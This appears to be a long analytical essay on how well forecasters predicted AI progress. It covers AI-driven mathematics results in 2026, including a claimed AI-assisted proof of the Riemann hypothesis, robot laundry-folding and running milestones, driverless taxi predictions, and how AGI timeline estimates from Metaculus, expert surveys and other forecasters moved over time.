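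That was one paper, and Litt's bet requires AI to write such papers regularly. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to a company statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the price of its existing model Sol. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that OpenAI had also tried Astra on the Millennium Problems and failed, and guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the problems it attempted. By then, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's list of open problems, mostly less interesting ones.

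An AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, followed in September. By then Tao was worried about the supply of problems. In a passage reposted by Willison (2026), he wrote that even a rumour of someone working on a problem could set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might therefore stop sharing their ideas.

### The 372 results of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and reported progress on roughly 9% of them. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved (about 6% of those it tried) and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

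The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The cost limit in Litt's bet is at least a hundred times that. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, although some people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding those, because a search can get lucky. The others included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast program can find even slightly better approximations than today's methods do. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards that proof for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports her first impressions, which were that OpenAI's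 paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help and that its central construction was "alien craziness". She could at least feel vindicated, since many colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. The computer scientist Omer Reingold joked that he had said nothing when AI came for Navier–Stokes, because he had never worked on it, and had realised things were serious when it reached a problem in his own area.

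Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from mathematicians over the next few days. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found that AI had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this, but perhaps a year later. That is closer than nearly any forecast on record, although he reported it only after the event. Henry Wilton was angry because he thought OpenAI had used up a resource that mathematicians had built over decades, and had skipped the journals that would have helped them digest the results. Others worried about how young mathematicians would now learn the subject or make a career in it.

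### The Riemann hypothesis

The result that Santens called science fiction concerned the Riemann zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. All the zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the real part of each of these zeros is exactly 1/2.

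The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If none has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly x^θ. Before October, nobody had proved this bound for any fixed θ below 1. OpenAI's paper proved it for θ = 7/8, and the Riemann hypothesis would give θ = 1/2. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. Leaving aside smaller factors, the October result allows an error of up to 100 trillion in the estimate, while the Riemann hypothesis would allow only about 100 million.

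On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased Claude model. He wrote that he had steered them both towards the right setting and that Claude had then far outpaced him. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his timeline, which begins with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The explanation is more than 250,000 pages long. The formal version has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it.

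| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, question on all six problems | November 2025 | December 2059 |
| Metaculus, question on Riemann alone | July 2026 | 2040s |
| Tao | October 2026 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, question on Riemann alone | November 2026, days before | 2035 |

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives Tao's date and the last one from Metaculus. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about Metaculus on the day of the announcement: "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." He considered the Riemann hypothesis the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland had said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it.

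Forecasters were wrong, but the median of 2035 exaggerates their error a little. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the community's actual view was probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026. A median nine years away also leaves some room for an early date, about a 7% chance each year if the chance were the same every year. In the last few days, forecasters were predicting something that had already happened, as they had with AlphaGo and AlphaStar.

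Forecasts from the six weeks before that are harder to excuse. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined proving the October result without also proving the full hypothesis. A forecaster could have taken this as a hint that a full proof was within reach. Scott Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, at a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off. He replied that one could no longer be sure of such things.

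AI was no better at forecasting its own progress. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. At a constant rate, its answer would put the median date for a proof about 150 years away. Claude's main mistake, which it recognised afterwards, was not considering why someone would ask that question at that time.

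The announcement leaves some forecasts unresolved. Metaculus' question about an independent AI requires a published, peer-reviewed solution, and Alpöge guided Claude through part of the work. Because of that guidance, Litt's prediction that AI would solve no Millennium Problem autonomously may still hold, although he surely didn't expect it to depend on the word "autonomously". The forecast date for the next solution by anyone, September 2031, was about five years too late.

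Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and OpenAI had also settled how fast a computer can multiply large grids of numbers (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). Forecasters may then have overcorrected. On Kalshi, the price of a contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

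### Counting the solved problems

A list of famous successes can mislead because it leaves out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead examined a fixed set, the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of these in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so this count also doesn't support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples.

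The ranking measures how much mathematicians talk about a problem, not how hard it is. Papers mention some conjectures constantly because other theorems depend on them. The 32 problems are also not independent, since one new method can solve several related ones, as the route from OpenAI's October paper to Alpöge's proof suggests. djbinder also chose his six-month period after seeing that it was extraordinary. These caveats don't come close to explaining a rate sixteen times the previous record.

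### Who expected it

A few people had predicted that AI would master mathematics early. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made the most careful argument. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a post written soon after the 2025 Olympiad, Hilton (2025) considered vastly superhuman mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between 2029 and 2033. By this he meant an AI that could return a formal proof or disproof of a problem within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found one in ten years. He expected this to happen while AI was still worse than people at most office jobs.

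His main reason was that a computer can check a proof. In board games and video games, where scoring is also easy and automatic, researchers had needed relatively little effort to get AI past human level. Progress in mathematics had already been faster than almost every forecast. He thought that, with sufficient scale, only two more ingredients would probably be needed: a way to generate endless new problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal language. Neither seemed far beyond the models of the time. He expected AI to improve more slowly at running a business, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

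Commenters questioned parts of this. One thought models would learn to check informal proofs well enough without translating them. Another said proofs might not be the bottleneck, since mathematicians also need ideas about what to prove. The second objection has held up better than most, because the unmet half of the 2016 survey task is coming up with the theorems to prove.

Hilton's dates now look too late, if anything. It is unclear whether AI has met his definition, because nobody knows how many of the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI failed to solve could have been solved by a person in ten years. But his reasoning explains how the best models in November 2026 could prove famous conjectures when, by METR's measure, they could handle only tasks that take a person about a week. Litt's reasoning did not explain this, because he had told Epoch AI that he would expect high-quality mathematics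 once models could do software projects that take a person six months.

Other forecasters were bolder. In February 2025, the writer L Rudolf L published a scenario in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Problem with almost no human help in 2025 or 2026. He got the year right, but he named the wrong company and predicted more autonomy than Alpöge described. A reader commenting on Hilton's post put the chance of superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026 at roughly 50% or more, and offered to bet on it, but only at better than even odds. A commenter on Aaronson's blog claimed to have won a one-penny bet that someone would resolve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027.

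Few people expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians before it reached human-level general intelligence. In October 2025, traders gave a 19% chance to Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, which would resolve to yes if an AI could solve any problem that a team of Fields medallists could. The market's creator had until recently assumed that such an AI would need general intelligence at that level first.

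## Robots and self-driving cars

Forecasters usually expected progress in robots and self-driving cars too early, though most expected AI to take much longer to master mathematics than it did. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry as well as a shop worker by the end of 2021, about 45 years before they expected it to prove publishable theorems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis. About two weeks later, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

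### Laundry, LEGO and a 5-kilometre race

Three of the survey's 32 tasks were physical, and about 30 people answered questions about each. The laundry task was to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The LEGO task was to assemble any set from its pieces and instructions, using robot hardware not designed specially for the job. The running task was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets.

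| Task | 10%, 50% and 90% dates, from those giving dates | Even odds, both groups combined | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2018, end of 2021, 2026 | Early 2022 | Close, but not clearly met |
| Any LEGO set | 2021, 2026, 2031 | Late 2024 | No well-publicised success |
| 5 km race | 2021, 2026, 2036 | Early 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |

A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could have built a system to do it within a year. Levermore judged that AI had met none of the three by February 2023.

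Laundry is hard for robots because cloth changes shape when touched. In 2022 researchers in California and Germany announced SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier robots. It succeeded 93% of the time, according to MPR News (2022). The same article quotes a dry cleaner's estimate that a person needs 20 minutes to fold an average load. If a load has 30 garments, that is 40 seconds each, and SpeedFolding took more than twice as long. The survey's median forecast therefore failed, even with the extra year its wording allows.

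The best robots may now be fast enough. In September 2026, XYZ announced that it had cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate (Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026)). But this is the company's own figure, and someone who folds clothes for a living probably takes less than 40 seconds. Home robots are slower. Weave Robotics' Isaac 0 takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, according to Electronics360 (2026). 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) reports that some home robots need several minutes per garment and may fail on unfamiliar clothes.

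The date by which laundry was given a 50% chance was therefore at least four or five years too early. It is too soon to judge the 90% forecast for mid-2026, because if a laboratory matches shop workers by mid-2027, one could argue that the task was already feasible a year earlier.

The LEGO forecast is harder to judge. In 2022 the Metaculus essay on AI milestones said it would be a surprise if robots began assembling LEGO sets within a few years, and no well-publicised robot can yet build whatever set it is handed. The combined forecast, which was for late 2024, looks too early. People who gave dates put the chance at 50% by mid-2026, so they aren't far wrong yet. Laboratories also have less reason to work on LEGO than on laundry, which several start-ups hope to sell as a service.

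Robots did much better at running. In April 2025, 21 robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished, the fastest in 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later a robot called Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, ran the same distance without remote control in 50 minutes 26 seconds. That was almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The robots ran in separate lanes from the people. Lightning hit a barricade near the finish, fell, and needed staff to help it up.

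At its average pace, Lightning would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes. Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track world record for the distance was 12 minutes 35 seconds.

The robot games in Beijing that August produced more records, but these are weaker evidence for this forecast because the races took place on an indoor track. The winner of the 1,500 metres took 2 minutes 22 seconds, while the human record is 3 minutes 26. The previous year's winning robot took 6 minutes 34, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for an investment fund, said in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that the winning machines were "barely humanoid". Their builders had removed the hands and many joints to save weight, and Walter said the robots couldn't stop without crashing.

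The survey asked whether a leading laboratory could build a robot that would beat the fastest people over 5 kilometres through a city. After Lightning's run, one almost certainly could, though no robot seems to have run such a race. Respondents who gave dates had predicted a 50% chance within ten years, and it took almost exactly that long. The combined forecast was about two years too late.

Respondents also got the order wrong. They expected robots to fold laundry first, then build LEGO, then win the race, but robots won the race first.

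### What the car companies promised

In December 2015, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In August 2016, Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021. Neither prediction came true. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by about 2017. None of the 18 with dates up to 2025 had come true by the start of 2026.

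Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, chose the items on the list and judged them himself. Executives also make promises to attract investors and customers, so their dates may be earlier than the dates they privately expect. Even so, 18 misses in the same direction is a very poor record.

Musk's more recent forecasts have been no better. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to 60 cars. He had also wanted to expand to six other cities by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of them. The cars carrying paying customers in Austin still had an employee on board to intervene.

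Researchers were more cautious than the executives. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of driving a truck better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Respondents who had studied in North America or Asia expected this in 10 or 11 years, and those who had studied in Europe expected it in 13.

### Brooks's dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most were predictions that something would not happen before a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he ruled on several of them early.

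| Prediction | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger wants, in one city | 2032 | Something very similar in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
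| Robots in use that carry parcels from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task, according to Brooks |

Predictions that something will not happen before a given year are easy to get right if the year is late enough. Brooks's dates deserve more credit because many people in 2018 thought them very pessimistic, and most have held up against the much earlier dates his rivals named. He also made a few predictions that something would happen by a given year, which could prove too optimistic. He now thinks one of these, that some major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, is in "grave danger". Overall, he thinks he was slightly too optimistic.

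Brooks's most disputed ruling is on driverless taxis, which he predicted for 2032 or later. He accepts that Alphabet's Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one eight years early. But he doesn't count this as a miss, because in 2018 people took "driverless" to mean that a car needed no human help. Waymo's remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and people believe cars need such help every few miles. Gig workers also earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

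Waiting for help from staff can delay self-driving cars. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that replies fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo had to suspend the service.

A commenter on calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. That figure doesn't show how often the cars asked for advice, because a disengagement means that the car leaves self-driving mode, and a car can ask for advice without leaving it.

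Brooks's prediction was about a taxi service that people could use, and on any ordinary reading it was far too pessimistic. He is right that remote help matters, especially for whether the taxis can make money. He can also point out that Waymo still chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own door. But in mid-2026 he relaxed his standard and agreed to count services like Waymo's towards his 50-city prediction.

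### Driverless taxis in 2026

Judgments about self-driving cars have depended a lot on when they were made. At the start of 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as having been proved right, because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets for blocking traffic and occasionally injuring people. A Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, suspended the service in late 2023 and shut it down a year later.

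Waymo kept growing, reaching 14 cities in September 2026 when it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars in its ten largest areas, a third of them around San Francisco (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). An estimate from August 2025 had put the total at about 1,800. In October 2026 Waymo announced that anyone with the app could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). It also added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week that month (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

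In California alone, Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo cut back on freeway driving in May after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars helped cause hours of traffic jams in San Francisco.

People can now reliably get a driverless taxi in parts of some cities, but most Americans can't. "Self-driving cars by 2020" could have meant a demonstration, a dependable service in a limited area, or cars in use nearly everywhere, and forecasters did worse on some of these than on others. Demonstrations came early. In October 2015, Google's car project, which became Waymo, drove a blind man around Austin with nobody else in the car. The executives wrongly assumed that dependable service and wide use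 would follow within a few years. A dependable local service took until about 2024, and driverless cars are still not in wide use. Brooks correctly predicted that the taxis would spread slowly, though he misjudged how soon a good local service would exist.

In its first survey, in 2025, the LEAP panel forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in cars that drive themselves within a set area without needing a person to take over. The share in late 2024 was 0.27%. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

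Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, taking it from 0.27% to 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. The experts' median would require it to triple every year. Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in the year to September 2026, which favours Mayland's assumption, although the two fleet estimates come from different sources and the number of trips per car can change. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulators and to the work of expanding city by city, which would be a milder form of the executives' mistake.

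### Whether robots are catching up

Engineers used to program a robot's movements by hand. In learned control, a neural network learns them from examples, such as recordings of people steering the robot's arms, or from trial and error in simulation. Most industrial robots still don't use learned control. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), which compares autonomous robots with people on speed and reliability, excludes the large majority of industrial robots because they follow scripts or a remote operator.

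Brooks doubts that learning will soon make robots good with their hands. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to do the wrong thing, because the methods mostly ignore forces and inertia. People rely on these when they catch a slipping plate or steady someone getting out of bed. Over eight years, he has seen suction grippers improve a lot and jointed hands very little. He predicts that robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in this, but several people who build humanoids agree that the public expects too much of them. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

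The strongest evidence against Brooks's view is how much robots improved during 2026. In January he dismissed the acrobatics in humanoid videos as theatre, rehearsed for one particular floor and performed without real-time sensing. Three months later the robot Lightning navigated a 21-kilometre course on its own. Forecasts about running no longer look too optimistic, and one based on the 2025 half-marathon would have predicted far too little progress. But Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that people who build robots consider sprinting the easy part. Walter agrees, describing locomotion as "mostly solved" and a good hand as still unsolved.

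Robots have also become useful in some narrow jobs. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes for customers and now handle about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026)). A humanoid robot from the company Figure moved over 90,000 components in an 11-month trial at a BMW factory.

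Homes are much less predictable than warehouses, which is partly why start-ups have begun with laundry. The robot can stay in one place while someone brings it the clothes, and dropping a shirt does no harm. Weave and another company, 1X, planned to start delivering home robots in late 2026. Weave's robot costs $8,000, or $449 a month. That is a high price for folding clothes, so the companies are trying to teach their robots other chores.

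The forecasts made in 2016 for manual work still look too optimistic, though less so than they did two years ago. If XYZ's figures are accurate, folding speed has risen from about 35 garments an hour in 2022 to more than 140. Brooks could still be right about hands, because a robot can fold a shirt on a table with two simple grippers, but more household jobs may be possible without hands than he expects.

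## How expected dates for general AI moved

Some forecasts give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do whatever people can do. Some definitions leave out physical work, and others require only a handful of tests. Nobody has ruled that AGI has arrived under any of the definitions below, so these forecasts have no scores yet. But several groups have answered the same question more than once, and most of them now give much earlier dates than they did in 2020.

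### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two popular questions about AGI. The easier one, about "weak" AGI, requires a single system to do several things that a typical college graduate could do without much trouble. It must do well on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, when given pictures of the questions. It must also interpret ambiguous sentences, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to it and try to tell whether it is a person.

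The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges trying to expose the system as a machine. The same system must answer expert-level questions in many subjects, pass programming interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions. Both questions require that the system be able to explain what it did.

| Date of forecast | Median for weak AGI | Median for the harder question |
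|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, before GPT-3 | 2050–2055 | – |
| 2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 | – |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | – |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Start of 2025, after o3 | – | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |

Expected dates first moved sharply in mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that forecasters took about 20 years off the date for weak AGI and then added 15 back "for approximately no reason". The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the number of forecasters on this question grew from about 20 to 747 by spring 2023, so part of the change in dates may be due to a change in who was answering.

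The expected date moved much earlier again in spring 2022. In April, Google described PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with far more computing power, whose scores kept improving about as researchers had predicted from its size. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median for weak AGI as 2028 by the end of October. That was about 14 years earlier than in March.

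ChatGPT came out a month later and made language models famous, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In response to the two releases, forecasters brought their expected date forward by only about two more years. They had already made most of their revision before the public took notice of language models.

Some forecasters thought the 2022 revision was overdue. One said the PaLM results had been predictable but still removed uncertainty. Another, a highly ranked forecaster called TemetNosce, said the community had been "wildly out of line" with progress beforehand, and kept to a forecast of the mid to late 2020s.

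After GPT-4, the median forecast for weak AGI was January 2026. That month passed without a ruling that weak AGI had arrived, so the forecast was somewhat too early, at least under the question's exact terms. The requirement to explore Montezuma's Revenge may be part of the reason, since a laboratory could build a very capable system without ever trying the game.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues that the harder question is too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI. The question may also be too lenient, because a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs or come up with a new scientific idea. The median forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to 35 in early 2022.

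### Why dates got later in 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, o1 and o3, and company leaders became very optimistic. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" in two or three years. The Metaculus forecast hardly changed, with a median of July 2031, only three months earlier than in spring 2023.

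During 2025 that median moved more than two years later, to November 2033. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, recorded in January 2026 by its podcast host Rob Wiblin, gives several reasons. People had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make them good at messier jobs such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models work longer on each question, which uses more computing power each time. The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates one to two years later after accounting for AI research getting harder as the easy improvements run out.

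But a forecast date can also get later just because time passes without AGI arriving. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year. The forecaster's median date would have been about six and a half years away, in mid-2031, much like the Metaculus median. A year later, with no AGI and no change of opinion, the median would have moved to mid-2032. On this simple assumption, a little under half of the 28-month delay came from the passage of time and the rest from forecasters becoming more pessimistic.

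In December 2025, programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish long pieces of work by itself, and in February 2026 Wiblin added a note saying that experts were shortening their timelines again. By July he had also withdrawn part of his argument about cost. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks, even as the tasks got longer. He now expected AGI about a year sooner than he had in January.

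### Asking researchers again

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which sounds nearly the same.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
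| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, even though AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 appeared in that time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023. The 2022 survey took place after PaLM but before ChatGPT, so researchers seem to have made their large revision about a year later than Metaculus forecasters did.

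The researchers put the date when AI could do every task 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The shrinking gap doesn't fit the well-known joke that AI is always 30 years away.

The forecast dates for AI doing every occupation are less credible. They moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, and in 2023 they were 69 years later than the dates for every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the gap should be small. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs that people would want a human to do, such as being a priest, or they may not have considered the question carefully. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, which would give a much later date than the 2047 usually quoted.

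These surveys also had mostly different respondents, although the question was the same. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, and the 2023 survey recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013, asked four groups when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The overall median was 2040, earlier than in any of the three later surveys, which complicates the idea that researchers' dates have steadily moved earlier. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the later ones, because matching a typical person in most professions is an easier standard than beating everyone at everything, and one of the groups came from a conference on AGI.

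### LEAP's two waves

LEAP uses a more detailed definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost at most five times as much as paying people for the same work. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast whether and when a majority of its members would agree that such a system existed.

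The median expert gave general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%, because the 50% figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. A straight line between their 2050 and 2065 dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057.

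This was the first time LEAP had asked for an AGI date, so there is no earlier answer to compare. But LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040, which used a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

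These data are unusually good because the same people answered the same question more than once. Their answers moved much less than headlines about timelines would suggest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

Other superforecasters had given very different dates. In 2022, those in the XPT gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, using the harder Metaculus definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, whose members had spent much more time on AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, considerably earlier than its 2022 forecasts.

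### Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date instead of relying on intuition. She estimated the computing power of a human brain, and then how much computing it would take to train an AI of similar power, which is far more than it takes to run one. She also projected how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much more people would be willing to spend on it. In her model, transformative AI, which Alexander describes as AI that can do everything as well as people can, becomes likely around when somebody can afford the training. Averaged over several versions, the model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

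Two years later she moved her own median from 2052 to 2040. Alexander counts four reasons for the change. About one and a half of them were that language models had turned out more impressive than she expected. Another was that she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, and the rest were corrections to the model, including the price of computing in 2020, which she had set too high. Faster AI progress than expected was therefore only part of the reason for the 12-year shift.

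### What a revised date can show

If a forecaster changes a date from 2050 to 2030, at least one of the two forecasts is probably badly wrong, but it could be the new one. If AGI arrived in 2048, the original date would have been closer. Dates that keep moving earlier suggest that people had been expecting too little progress, but they don't prove it while the outcome is unknown. They also raise the question of whether forecasters should have seen the next revision coming.

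The fact that so many groups moved their dates in the same direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all reacting to the same few models. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, pointed out in 2022 that people often revise their forecasts around a big release because it prompts them to reconsider the question, not because they learned anything from it. He had moved his own forecast less than others had, since he already expected AGI soon.

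In March 2026 Paul Christiano wrote that the world was around the 90th percentile of the AI timelines he had given in 2019 and 2021, meaning he had thought there was only about a one-in-ten chance of progress this fast. This is more useful evidence than a new date because it is closer to a scored forecast, although it is still his own judgement of how he did.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI 2027 forecasters have revised their dates most often. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. He moved the date because METR's time horizon was growing faster than he expected. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three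 years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

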